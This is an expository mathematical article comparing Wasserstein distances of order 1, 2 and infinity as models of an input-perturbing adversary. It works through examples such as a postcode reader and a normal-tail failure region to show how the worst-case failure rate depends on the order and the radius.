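# Wasserstein distances of order 1, 2 and infinity as models of an adversary, and the worst-case failure rate under each

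## What the order of a Wasserstein distance limits

A Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least movement that turns one into the other. Researchers in statistics, operations research and machine learning use it to describe changes in the data a system receives. They choose a reference distribution and a radius ε, then consider every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the reference. This set is called a Wasserstein ball, and it can be read as the options open to an adversary who can move inputs only by a limited amount.

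Each value of a number p, called the order, defines one Wasserstein distance. The common orders are 1, 2 and infinity, written W1, W2 and W-infinity. Under order infinity, no single input may move further than ε. Under order 1 or 2, the limit applies only to an average, so a few inputs may move much further than ε if most of the others stay where they are.

### Failure rates before and after a shift

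Suppose an engineer tests a system for reading handwritten postcodes on images from one sorting office, and finds it misreads 2 in every 1,000. The distribution of those images is the reference distribution, P. The images that the system misreads make up its failure region, F, and the failure rate is the probability that an image from P falls in F, here 0.002. The distance to failure, d(x), is how far an input x must move to reach F, and is zero if the system already fails on x.

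The failure rate of 0.002 depends on both the system and P. If the office buys a new scanner or somebody starts to alter envelopes on purpose, the failure region F stays the same but the probabilities of the images change. Images that used to fall just outside F may now fall inside it. The test result does not measure this risk, because it counts the inputs in F but not those close to it.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that assuming one knows the distribution precisely is unrealistic in many practical settings, and that decisions based on this assumption can be sensitive to errors in it. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single distribution with a set of candidates and evaluates each decision under the worst of them. The worst-case failure rate is then the highest probability of F over all distributions in the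 set.

A worst-case failure rate is only as informative as the set of distributions it is computed over. Early work in the field, beginning with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of stock decisions under uncertain demand, fixed quantities such as the mean and variance and admitted every distribution that matched them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so sets of this kind always include implausible members. Later authors admitted only distributions near the reference, which requires a measure of nearness. One option is the Pearson χ²-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs. A ball under this divergence contains only distributions that give zero probability wherever the reference does. So if the system never fails under the reference, it never fails under any distribution in the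 ball, whatever the radius, and the model excludes an attacker who invents a new kind of input. A Wasserstein ball does not have this restriction, because probability can move to inputs that had none under the reference.

### Transport plans and the ground cost

Kuhn and colleagues explain the movement with two piles of sand. A transport plan describes how to reshape the first pile into the second. For each location in the first pile, it gives the share of the sand there that goes to each destination, so it may split the sand at one location between several destinations. Formally, a plan π is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x alone has the distribution P and y alone has the distribution Q.

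A Wasserstein distance also depends on the ground cost, c(x, y), which is the distance between two individual inputs. For images, it might be the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, and for loan applications, a weighted sum of the changes in each field. The same shift can be small under one ground cost and large under another, so a radius is meaningful only for a specified ground cost.

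For a finite order p, the distance is

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over plans π of the mean of c(x, y)^p )^(1/p).

In other words, one raises each movement to the power p, averages over all the mass, picks the plan with the smallest average, and takes the p-th root. The root puts the result back into the units of the ground cost. W1 is then the smallest achievable mean movement and W2 the smallest achievable root-mean-square movement. For order infinity the largest movement takes the place of the average:

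W-infinity(P, Q) = min over plans π of the largest c(x, y) under π,

where "largest" disregards movements that have probability zero. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives an equivalent test: W-infinity is at most r exactly when some plan moves nothing further than r.

Because a Wasserstein distance is a minimum over transport plans, it depends only on the two distributions, not on how one was actually turned into the other. Suppose five books stand at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a shelf, and someone moves the first to position 5. That book has moved 5 places, but moving every book by one place would also have left books at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the books are interchangeable, all three distances between the old and new arrangements are therefore 1. A long move counts as long only if no chain of short moves could have produced the same result.

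### How far a small share of inputs can move

Peyré compares the orders using a simple case in which all the probability starts at one point and a share t of it moves by one unit. The Wasserstein distance of order p between the original and new distributions is then t^(1/p). For a share of 1 per cent, this is 0.01 under W1, 0.1 under W2 and 1 under W-infinity. If the share moves by Δ units instead, the Wasserstein distance is Δ times as large, so the largest share that can move by Δ within a radius ε is (ε/Δ)^p, as long as Δ is at least ε.

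| Distance moved | Largest share under W1 | Largest share under W2 | Largest share under W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2ε | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 10ε | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 100ε | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |

W1 and W2 set a pooled budget, so if some inputs move only slightly or not at all, others can move a long way. W2 limits long movements more than W1 does, because a movement ten times as long uses a hundred times as much of the budget. Kuhn and colleagues describe how the longest movements count for more as the order p grows, until in the limit only the largest distance matters, regardless of how much mass moves that far. This limit, W∞, gives each input its own budget, and no input can use what another leaves over.

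Total variation, another common distance between distributions, is at the opposite extreme from W-infinity. Kuhn and colleagues show that it also comes from a transport problem, with a cost of 1 for any movement and 0 for none. It therefore depends only on how much mass moves, whereas W-infinity depends only on how far mass moves, and W1 and W2 depend on both.

W1 limits only the average distance that mass moves, so an adversary can move a small share of it very far. For a convex loss that grows at a bounded rate over an unlimited input space, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst expected loss over a W1 ball of radius ε equals the expected loss under the reference distribution plus ε times the loss's steepest rate of growth. Usually no single distribution attains this value. Their proof approaches it by moving a share q of the mass a distance ε/q and letting q shrink towards zero. A failure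 rate behaves differently because an adversary gains nothing by pushing an input deeper into the failure region. But W1 still lets the adversary move a few inputs into that region from very far away if those are the ones it can use.

The share can also be a share of time. Suppose the postcode reader meets its usual images, with distribution P, on 99 days in 100 and images from another distribution Q on the remaining day. Peyré shows that the p-th power of W_p is convex, so the mixture of the two is at most a hundredth as far from P as Q is under W1, and at most a tenth as far under W2. W-infinity gives no such reduction, because it counts rare movements in full.

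When every input moves by the same amount in the same direction, the Wasserstein distance equals the length of that shift, whatever the order. Peyré proves that, in Euclidean space, W_p is at least the distance the mean moves for every finite order p. A uniform shift meets this lower bound.

### Why the W-infinity ball is the smallest

At equal radius the three balls lie one inside another. To see this, fix any transport plan. Its mean movement is at most its root-mean-square movement, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality), and its root-mean-square movement is at most its largest. Now take the plan that is best for W2. Its mean movement is no greater than W2, and W1 is the smallest mean movement over all plans, so W1 ≤ W2. Repeating the argument with the best plan for W-infinity gives

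W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W-infinity.

Any distribution within ε of the reference under W-infinity is also within ε under W2, and any distribution within ε under W2 is also within ε under W1. Lowering the order from infinity to 2, and then to 1, therefore keeps all of the adversary's options and may add new ones, so the worst-case failure rate can only stay the same or rise.

The three distances can differ widely for the same change. If an adversary moves one of one hundred identical inputs by 5 units, the new distribution is 0.05 from the original under W1, 0.5 under W2 and 5 under W-infinity. A ball of radius 0.1 contains the new distribution only under W1, a ball of radius 1 contains it under W1 and W2, and only a ball of radius at least 5 contains it under all three.

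Enlarging the radius can partly offset the difference between orders. If no two inputs are further apart than D, Peyré's comparison of the orders gives W2 ≤ √(D × W1), so with D = 1 a W2 ball of radius 0.1 covers the whole W1 ball of radius 0.01. For W-infinity, the same comparison gives only the bound D, which holds for any two distributions on such a space. No small per-input budget covers everything a small pooled budget allows, so a defence against the first does not in general guarantee protection against the second.

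### The W-infinity ball as an attack on every input

The W-infinity ball is more familiar in machine learning as an attacker who sees every input and may change each one by up to ε.

Suppose that such an attacker turns each input x into some other input no further than ε away. The pairs of old and new inputs form a transport plan in which nothing moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. In the other direction, take any distribution Q in the ball. Some plan leads from P to Q without a movement above ε, and under that plan mass can end in F only if it started within ε of F. The probability of F under Q is then at most the probability, under P, that d(x) ≤ ε. The attacker reaches this bound by moving each input that is within reach to a point where the system fails. Hence

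worst-case failure rate under W-infinity = probability under P that d(x) ≤ ε.

If 30 of every 1,000 postcode images lie within ε of the failure region, counting the 2 that already fail, the worst-case failure rate is 3 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues prove more generally that the worst expected loss over a W-infinity ball equals the average, under the reference distribution, of the worst loss within ε of each input. For failures, their mild conditions require a bounded input space that includes its boundary and a failure region that includes its edge, so that an input exactly ε away can reach it.

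For a classifier, the equivalence also requires the correct label to stay fixed while the adversary changes the image, because whether an answer is wrong depends on both. Making the ground cost of any label change infinite enforces this rule. Without this rule, the adversary could relabel a legible "7" as a "1", and the system's correct answer would count as a failure.

Training on the worst change to each input is known in machine learning as adversarial training, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats the usual version as a special case of robust optimisation over Wasserstein balls. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) makes the same identification for attacks at order infinity and adds, citing work by Staib and Jegelka from 2017, that the adversary is strictly stronger at every finite order. (The "Wasserstein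 attacks" in some papers on image classifiers are a different use of the distance, in which the mass that moves is pixel brightness within a single image.)

The per-input budget also makes the worst case easier to compute. In *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems*, Xie, Zhang and Ahmed (2021) represent the W-infinity ball around N samples as N points, each within the radius of its own sample. The ball also contains distributions that split one sample's mass between several destinations, but splitting cannot raise the failure rate above what results from moving all of that mass to the worst destination. For the problems they study, Xie and colleagues can then solve N problems, one per sample. They find no such straightforward separation at finite orders, because the samples share one budget. The adversary must choose which inputs to move, and to maximize the failure rate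 it does best to start with those closest to failure.

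## How the worst-case failure rate is computed: ten inputs

Suppose a test set holds ten equally likely inputs and the system handles all of them correctly. Their distances from the failure region are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. An adversary with radius ε = 1 can raise the failure rate to 40 per cent under W1, 25.6 per cent under W2 and 10 per cent under W-infinity.

The W-infinity figure is the easiest to check because it is the reference probability that d(x) ≤ ε, and only one of the ten inputs lies within distance 1.

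### Nearest inputs first

When the order p is finite, all inputs share one budget. Making input x fail uses at least d(x)^p of that budget, multiplied by the probability of x. Moving an input to a point outside the failure region, or past the region's edge, uses budget without causing any more failures. The adversary's only sensible options for each input are therefore to leave it alone or to move it to the nearest point where the system fails.

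Now suppose a plan moves an input at distance 5 and leaves an equally likely input at distance 2 where it is. Exchanging the two keeps the failure rate the same and saves budget, which the adversary can spend on other inputs. The best plan therefore moves inputs in order of their distance to failure, starting with the smallest, until the budget runs out. The distance at which it stops is the cut-off distance, u. If no single distance carries positive probability, two equations give the result:

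mean under P of d(x)^p, counting only inputs with d(x) ≤ u, = ε^p

worst-case failure rate = probability under P that d(x) ≤ u.

The mean in the first equation is taken over all inputs, and those that stay in place contribute zero. Inputs that already fail also contribute zero, so they count as failures without using any budget. If the adversary has enough budget to move every input, the worst-case failure rate is 100 per cent.

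With ten equally likely inputs, it is simpler to add up the distances, each raised to the power p, than to average them. The sum can be at most 10 × ε^p, which is 10 at every finite order p when ε = 1. Under W1, making the first four inputs fail takes a total distance of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which reaches the limit, so the failure rate is 40 per cent. These four inputs move 2.5 on average, but the average over all ten is 1, the most the radius allows.

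Under W2, each distance is squared before it counts toward the adversary's limit of 10. Moving the first two inputs uses 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 5 for the third input, and moving all of that input would use 9. The adversary therefore moves 5/9 of its probability, for a failure rate of (2 + 5/9)/10, or 25.6 per cent. Under order 4, moving the first input uses 1 and moving all of the second would use 16, so the adversary can move only 9/16 of the second.

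| Order | Cost of the four nearest inputs | Inputs moved whole | Share of the next input moved | Cut-off distance u | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | none | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 2 | 5/9 | 3 | 25.6% |
| 4 | 1, 16, 81, 256 | 1 | 9/16 | 2 | 15.6% |
| Infinity | no shared budget | 1 | none | 1 | 10% |

For orders above 4, the transport cost of the second input is 2^p, and the failure rate is 10 per cent plus 90 per cent divided by 2^p. At order 10 the rate has fallen to 10.1 per cent, close to the W-infinity value.

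*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) states this greedy rule for order 1 and any N samples. The rule sorts the samples by distance to failure and finds the largest j for which the j smallest distances add up to at most Nε. It then divides what is left of Nε by the next distance to get a share q. The worst-case failure rate is (j + q)/N. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives the rule for every finite order p, with each distance raised to the power p and a total budget of Nε^p.

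The result also depends on which inputs share a budget. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) give the adversary a separate budget for each class of inputs, so it cannot use one class's budget on another. Suppose the five nearest inputs in the example are images of cats and the five furthest are images of dogs. A W1 radius of 1 for each class gives each class a total budget of 5. The adversary moves two and two-thirds of the cats and five-sixths of one dog, and the failure rate falls from 40 to 35 per cent. Under W-infinity it stays at 10 per cent, because each input already had its own budget.

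### Splitting the last input

Moving 5/9 of an input makes sense if the input stands for a tenth of the system's future traffic, because the adversary can then alter it on five occasions out of nine. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, describe this as a random draw for inputs exactly at the cut-off distance. The adversary moves such an input with a probability equal to the budget left after moving all nearer inputs, divided by the budget needed to move every input at that distance.

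At most one sample needs to be split. Gao and Kleywegt explain that choosing how much of each sample to move is a linear programme with a single budget constraint, and such a programme has an optimal solution with at most one fractional share.

If the adversary could not split an input's probability, the worst-case failure rate would be only 20 per cent under W2 and 10 per cent under order 4. Splitting makes a large difference here because the example has only ten inputs. With N equally likely samples, it adds less than 1/N to the failure rate, which is less than 0.1 percentage points for a test set of 1,000 images.

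When the distance to failure varies continuously, no splitting is needed. If d(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and ε = 1, the first equation above becomes u^(p+1) = 10(p + 1). The cut-off distance u is then 4.47 under W1, 3.11 under W2 and 2.19 under W4, so the failure rates are 44.7, 31.1 and 21.9 per cent. The W-infinity rate is again 10 per cent.

### The duality theorem for failure probabilities

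Blanchet and Murthy prove a formula for the worst-case failure rate that holds for almost any reference distribution, including distributions over whole paths in time, such as an insurer's reserves from day to day. It requires only that the failure region include its own edge. In the notation used here, the formula is

worst-case failure rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε^p + mean under P of max(0, 1 − λd(x)^p) ].

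The number λ is a penalty on using the budget. Suppose an adversary gains 1 for each failure and loses λd(x)^p for moving input x. Its net gain from moving x is then 1 − λd(x)^p, and it moves x only if this is positive. The formula adds these positive net gains to λ times the whole budget, then minimizes the sum over λ.

For every λ ≥ 0, the failure rate is at most λε^p plus the mean of max(0, 1 − λd(x)^p). To see why, take any transport plan within the budget, and suppose it moves x by a distance c. If x ends in the failure region, then c is at least d(x), so max(0, 1 − λd(x)^p) + λc^p is at least 1. If x ends elsewhere, this sum is at least 0. The mean of the sum over the plan is therefore at least the plan's failure rate. It is also at most the stated bound, because the mean of c^p is at most ε^p.

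In the ten-input example under W1, a Lagrange multiplier of 1/2 gives an upper bound of 55 per cent on the failure rate, and a multiplier of 1/3 gives 43.3 per cent. A multiplier of 1/4 gives 1/4 + (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)/10, which is 40 per cent. The greedy plan reaches 40 per cent, so this is the highest failure rate of any distribution in the ball, and no other multiplier can give a smaller upper bound. Under W2, the best multiplier is 1/9, which gives an upper bound of 25.6 per cent, and the greedy plan also reaches this rate.

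The optimal multiplier λ* also determines the cut-off distance, since u = (1/λ*)^(1/p). Using the wrong multiplier can only make the computed failure rate too high. Blanchet and Murthy point out that the formula involves only the reference distribution, which is usually easy to sample from. One can therefore draw samples and either minimise over λ, or estimate the expected value of (distance moved)^p when everything within distance u is moved, and increase u until that value reaches ε^p.

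When no input needs splitting, the theorem implies that the worst-case failure rate is the reference probability of an enlarged failure region, which contains the original region and every input within distance u of it. Under W-infinity, u equals ε. Under a finite order p, u is at least ε, because no input moves farther than u, and if u were smaller than ε, the average p-th power of the distance moved could not reach ε^p.

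The margin at a finite order also depends on how many inputs lie close to failure. Suppose an engineer improves the system so that the four nearest inputs in the example lie at distance 20. The W-infinity failure rate falls from 10 per cent to zero. Under W1, the adversary still has a total budget of 10, which is enough to move the input at distance 5 and five-sixths of the one at distance 6 to failure. The failure rate falls to 18.3 per cent, but the cut-off distance rises from 4 to 6 because fewer inputs lie close to failure.

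*On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2020) derives an equivalent condition for order 1 by replacing λ with its reciprocal, which is the cut-off distance at this order. The worst-case failure rate is at most α exactly when the nearest share α of the inputs is on average at least ε/α from failure. In the example, the four nearest inputs have an average distance of 2.5, which equals ε/α = 1/0.4.

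Chen and colleagues use the same relation to find the smallest radius at which the adversary can make a given share of the inputs fail. For a share of 20 per cent, the adversary must move the inputs at distances 1 and 2, which takes a radius of 0.3 under W1, 0.71 under W2, 1.14 under W4 and 2 under W-infinity. A W1 radius of 0.3 and a W-infinity radius of 2 therefore give this system the same worst-case failure rate.

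### Radii from one observed shift

The failure rates in the table above fall as the order rises, as they must when every ball has the same radius. But an engineer rarely has reason to believe that the largest movement and the average movement are both limited to 1.

Suppose instead that the engineer has a record of one past shift, in which a fraction f of the inputs moved a distance D and the rest did not move. The plan that describes this shift has a mean powered movement of f × D^p, so its root gives the radius

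W_p = f^(1/p) × D.

Blanchet and Murthy observe that any transport plan gives a valid upper bound on the distance, so a ball with this radius always contains the observed shift. The formula is exact if the moved inputs land at least D from every input in the reference distribution, because every plan must then move a fraction f at least that far. If they land closer, the formula may give too large a radius. For the five books on a shelf, it gives 1 under W1, 2.24 under W2 and 5 under W-infinity, although the true distance is 1 under all three.

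The formula was right under W1 even for the books. It is right whenever all the moves point in the same direction, because the mean then moves by f × D, and W1 cannot be smaller than the distance the mean moves.

Now let 1 per cent of the inputs move by 10, to places far from all other inputs. The radius is 0.1 under W1, 1 under W2, 3.16 under order 4 and 10 under W-infinity. The adversary faces the same ten inputs as before:

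- Under W1, the total budget is 1, which pays for the nearest input only. The failure rate is 10 per cent.
- Under W2, the radius is still 1 and the failure rate is still 25.6 per cent.
- Under order 4, the total budget is 1,000. The five nearest inputs cost 979 together, and the remaining 21 pays for a small part of the sixth, which costs 1,296. The failure rate is 50.2 per cent.
- Under W-infinity, every input may move by 10, so all of them can fail and the rate is 100 per cent.

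The ranking reverses when the radii come from the same shift instead of being equal. W1 now gives the lowest failure rate rather than the highest.

The observed shift moved only 1 per cent of the inputs, so it could have raised the failure rate by at most one percentage point. Each ball contains that shift and many others. The W-infinity ball needs a radius of 10 to include it, which lets the adversary move every input by up to 10. The W1 ball only lets the adversary move more inputs by proportionally less, such as 10 per cent of them by 1 instead of 1 per cent by 10.

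### When the ranking reverses

Dividing the budget constraint by D^p shows why the order matters. The adversary may move inputs as long as the mean of (d(x)/D)^p, counting inputs that stay as zero, is at most f. If an input is closer to failure than D, the ratio d(x)/D is below 1, so moving it uses less of the budget as the order rises. If the input is further away than D, the ratio is above 1, and moving it uses more of the budget as the order rises.

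So if every input is within D of failure, raising the order never lowers the worst-case failure rate, and under W-infinity the rate is 100 per cent. The example meets this condition, because D = 10 and the furthest input is exactly 10 from failure.

This condition is sufficient for the reversal but stricter than necessary, because how far an input must move matters only if the adversary moves it. If the cut-off distance at one order is at most D, the adversary can make the same moves at every higher order. The following table gives the radius, computed from the formula, for five shifts with the same ten inputs.

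| Observed shift | W1 | W2 | Order 4 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs move by 10 | 10% | 25.6% | 50.2% | 100% |
| 1% of inputs move by 5 | 5% | 13.8% | 25.6% | 50% |
| 20% of inputs move by 5 | 40% | 48% | 52.1% | 50% |
| 50% of inputs move by 2 | 40% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 20% |
| All inputs move by 1 | 40% | 25.6% | 15.6% | 10% |

When 1 per cent of the inputs move by 5, the ranking reverses and W1 gives the lowest rate, even though half of the ten inputs lie further than 5 from failure. When half of the inputs move by 2, W1 again gives the highest rate. Its cut-off distance is 4, and the inputs at distances 3 and 4 use a smaller share of the budget under W1 than under any higher order. When 20 per cent move by 5, the rates rise up to order 4 and then fall. The budget at order 4 covers all five inputs within distance 5 and about a fifth of the next one, which cannot reach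 failure under W-infinity.

A uniform shift gives the same radius at every order, so the original ranking holds again. If every input moves by 1 straight towards failure, only the nearest one fails. This failure rate of 10 per cent is the worst case in the W-infinity ball of radius 1. The W1 ball of the same radius contains the uniform shift but also allows plans in which six inputs stay still and their share of the budget goes to the other four, so its worst case is 40 per cent.

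Whether the order matters after such a calibration also depends on what one measures. For a loss that rises linearly with the input, Kuhn and colleagues calculate that an adversary can raise the average loss over the worst share β of cases by up to ε × β^(−1/p) times the slope of the loss. With equal radii and β = 1 per cent, this is 100ε times the slope under W1 and 10ε times under W2. But if the radius comes from a shift in which the same share β moved by D, the powers of β cancel and the increase is D times the slope at every finite order. The worst-case failure rate still depends on the order, because the adversary can spread the budget over more inputs than the share that originally moved.

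### What can justify a radius

W1 therefore describes a stronger adversary than W-infinity at equal radii, but may not when the two radii describe the same event. The comparison has no practical meaning without a reason for each radius.

One possible reason is sampling error: a reference distribution made of N samples differs from the distribution they came from, even when nothing has shifted. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) chooses the radius so that the ball around the samples contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β. The worst-case failure rate is then an upper bound on the true failure rate with the same confidence. This radius cannot represent an attacker's budget for deliberate changes, because it shrinks as the engineer collects more samples and the budget does not.

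Xie recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. This reduces needless caution, but it has the same limitation if the held-out data come from the same source as the rest. A record of past shifts, as in the example above, reflects the threat more directly, provided future shifts resemble the recorded ones.

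Gao and Kleywegt also advise choosing an order p high enough that the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of distance. Otherwise, an adversary with any positive radius can make the expected loss infinite. For failure rates, every order from 1 upwards is high enough, because a failure counts as 1 however far the input has moved.

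## A failure rate below one in a million

In the ten-input example, one input in ten lay within the radius of the failure region. When almost no input lies that close, the choice of order can change the worst-case failure rate by a factor of many thousands. Suppose each input is a single number x from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails whenever x is 5 or more. The reference failure rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about one in 3.5 million. With the ordinary distance |x − y| as ground cost and a radius ε of 0.1, an adversary can raise this rate to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ under W-infinity, 0.27 per cent under W2 and 3.6 per cent under W1.

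### The three integrals

The input x follows a standard normal distribution and fails at 5 or above, and G(t) is the probability that x is at least t. Under W-infinity, the adversary can move each input by at most 0.1, so only inputs of 4.9 or more can reach the failure region. The worst-case failure rate is therefore G(4.9) = 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1.7 times the reference rate.

Under a finite order the adversary moves the nearest inputs first, which here means every input between some threshold t and 5. The cut-off distance is u = 5 − t, and the budget determines t:

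W1: ∫ from t to 5 of (5 − x) φ(x) dx = 5[G(t) − G(5)] − φ(t) + φ(5) = 0.1

W2: ∫ from t to 5 of (5 − x)² φ(x) dx = 26[G(t) − G(5)] − (10 − t)φ(t) + 5φ(5) = 0.1² = 0.01

The first equation gives t = 1.80 and u = 3.20, so the worst-case failure rate under W1 is G(1.80), or 3.6 per cent. The second gives t = 2.79 and u = 2.21, so the worst-case rate under W2 is G(2.79), or 0.27 per cent.

The gap arises because, under W1, the adversary can leave about 96 per cent of inputs where they are and use their share of the budget to move the rest by 2.8 on average, 28 times the radius. Under W-infinity, it can cause additional failures only among inputs between 4.9 and 5, which have a total probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

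### A floor that depends on distance

Under a Wasserstein distance of finite order p, an adversary with radius ε can move a share (ε/D)^p of the inputs by a distance D. If at least that share lies within D of failure, the worst-case failure rate is at least (ε/D)^p.

The adversary can move at most a share (ε/D)^p of the inputs into failure from distance D or more, so the worst-case failure rate is at most (ε/D)^p plus the reference probability that d(x) is below D. If nearly all inputs lie at about the same distance D from failure, the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal and the rate is about (ε/D)^p.

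This formula depends very little on the tail of the reference distribution, meaning its probabilities for extreme values. If every input equals 0, the system never fails under the reference distribution, and the W-infinity rate is zero for any radius below 5. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case rate is still 2 per cent under W1 and 0.04 per cent under W2. The normal distribution gives higher rates because some of its inputs are less than 5 away from the failure region, but this difference matters less as the failure region moves further away.

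| System fails at | Reference rate | W-infinity | W2 | (0.1/D)² | W1 | 0.1/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.27% | 0.04% | 3.6% | 2% |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.13% | 0.028% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.025% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.0040% | 0.0025% | 0.58% | 0.5% |

(Here D is the distance from the mean input, 0, to the failure region.)

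From the first row to the last, the reference rate falls by 82 orders of magnitude. The W-infinity rate falls with it and is never more than 7.4 times as large, while the W1 rate falls by a factor of about 6 and the W2 rate by a factor of about 67.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) proves the lower bound for W2 in any number of dimensions. The reference distribution is standard normal, and the failure region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. As the region moves outwards and the distance r from the mean to its nearest point grows, the worst-case failure rate is eventually at least about ε²/r², while the reference rate falls exponentially.

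The proof starts from the budget equation. No input moves further than the cut-off distance u, so ε² is at most u² times the worst-case failure rate. The proof then shows that u/r tends to 1, so r² can replace u² in the limit. Because a normal distribution has so little probability far from its mean, this bound and the upper bound above together imply that r² times the rate tends to ε².

### Estimating the cut-off by importance sampling

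Few real systems have a failure region simple enough for the integrals above, so an engineer would usually estimate the worst-case rate by simulation. The duality theorem reduces this to finding the cut-off distance u and then estimating the reference probability that d(x) is at most u.

Both steps are hard when failures are rare. Ahn and colleagues show that the enlarged failure region, which contains every input within u of failure, moves away from the mean as r grows, though more slowly than r. In the one-dimensional example, its edge is at 2.8 when the system fails at 5, 3.5 when it fails at 10, and 3.9 when it fails at 20. In the last case, only one ordinary draw in 25,000 lands in the enlarged region, and the other draws contribute nothing to either estimate.

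Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that reaches the region of interest often. It then weights each draw by the ratio of the true density to the sampling density, which removes the bias. The algorithm of Ahn and colleagues first rotates the coordinates so that the nearest failure point lies along the first one, at distance r. For a trial value of u, the whole enlarged region then lies beyond r − u in that direction. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

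1. Draw N values of Y from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and draw the remaining coordinates from the standard normal distribution.
2. For a trial u, set the first coordinate to r − u + Y/(r − u), so that every draw starts at or beyond the near edge of the enlarged region.
3. Estimate the mean of d(x)² over inputs within distance u of failure, using the weighted draws.
4. Adjust u until this estimate reaches ε².
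5. With the same draws and the final u, estimate the probability that d(x) is at most u.

Changing u only shifts and rescales the first coordinate, so the search in step 4 can reuse the same random draws. The exponential distribution suits this purpose because a normal variable that exceeds a high threshold t does so by about 1/t on average.

Their main theorem concerns the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the probability being estimated. With ordinary sampling and a fixed number of draws, the relative error grows as the probability falls, because fewer draws land in the region. The new algorithm's relative error shrinks towards zero as r grows, at least as fast as 1/(r(r − u)). Specialists call this property vanishing relative error and rarely achieve it for distributions with thin tails.

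In experiments on a two-dimensional toy problem and on losses from a portfolio of options, the algorithm had lower variance than both ordinary sampling and exponential twisting, an older form of importance sampling. But the cut-offs and probabilities printed for the toy problem are inconsistent with its stated radius, because they break the inequality that ε² is at most u² times the failure rate. They would satisfy it if the cut-off column listed squared distances. The efficiency theorem, which does not depend on these figures, covers normal reference distributions, convex failure regions and order 2. Ahn and colleagues leave other cases to later work.

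### The order as a tail exponent

The floor (ε/D)^p is a power law in D whose exponent is the order p. Statisticians also describe heavy-tailed distributions by an exponent, called the tail index. A distribution has tail index β if the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−β), so a smaller index means a heavier tail.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) proves a matching result for heavy-tailed references. It uses a Wasserstein distance of order 1 on the positive numbers, with |x^s − y^s| as the ground cost. For any reference whose tail index is greater than s, the highest probability of exceeding x among distributions within distance δ of the reference behaves like δ × x^(−s) for large x.

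The exponent s is part of their ground cost, not the order of the distance, but it has the same effect on distant movements. Moving an ordinary input to a very large x has a transport cost of about x^s, as it would under order s with the plain distance |x − y|. With δ = ε^s, their limit is exactly (ε/x)^s.

If the reference distribution has tail index 4, doubling the level at which the system fails reduces both the reference failure rate and the worst-case rate under W-infinity by a factor of about 16. The worst-case rate falls only by a factor of 4 under W2 and 2 under W1. Birghila and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to even a very small Wasserstein ball containing distributions whose tails decay at quite different rates, and they describe the resulting bounds as conservative.

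Deo and Murthy (2025) show in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* that any ball of finite order p contains distributions with tails as heavy as a power law whose index is slightly above p, whether the reference is normal or heavy-tailed. The index can't equal p because a tail that falls exactly as x^(−p) has an infinite p-th moment, so its distribution is infinitely far from a thin-tailed reference. The exponent p therefore describes how the worst-case failure rate falls as the failure threshold rises, with a different distribution attaining the worst case at each threshold.

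### How much the radius decides

Deo and Murthy regard this behaviour as a distortion. They consider a supplier, for example of electricity, who chooses capacity so that demand exceeds it in at most a share α of cases. If cost is proportional to capacity and the supplier guards against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of order p, the cost must grow roughly as α^(−1/p) or faster as α shrinks.

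In the normal example, let x be demand, let ε = 0.1, and let the worst-case failure rate α be one in a million. The supplier then needs a capacity of 4.75 under the reference distribution, 4.85 under W-infinity, about 105 under W2, and about 100,000 under W1. The last two figures are close to ε/α^(1/p), where p is the order of the distance, and the normal distribution adds only about 5 to each.

For failures this rare, a finite-order bound with a fixed radius depends mostly on the radius, so improving the system also has little effect on it. Moving the point of failure from 5 to 6 divides the reference rate by 290 and the W-infinity rate by 264, but it only halves the W2 rate and lowers the W1 rate by a quarter. Doubling the radius to 0.2 would then raise both the W2 and W1 rates above their levels before the improvement.

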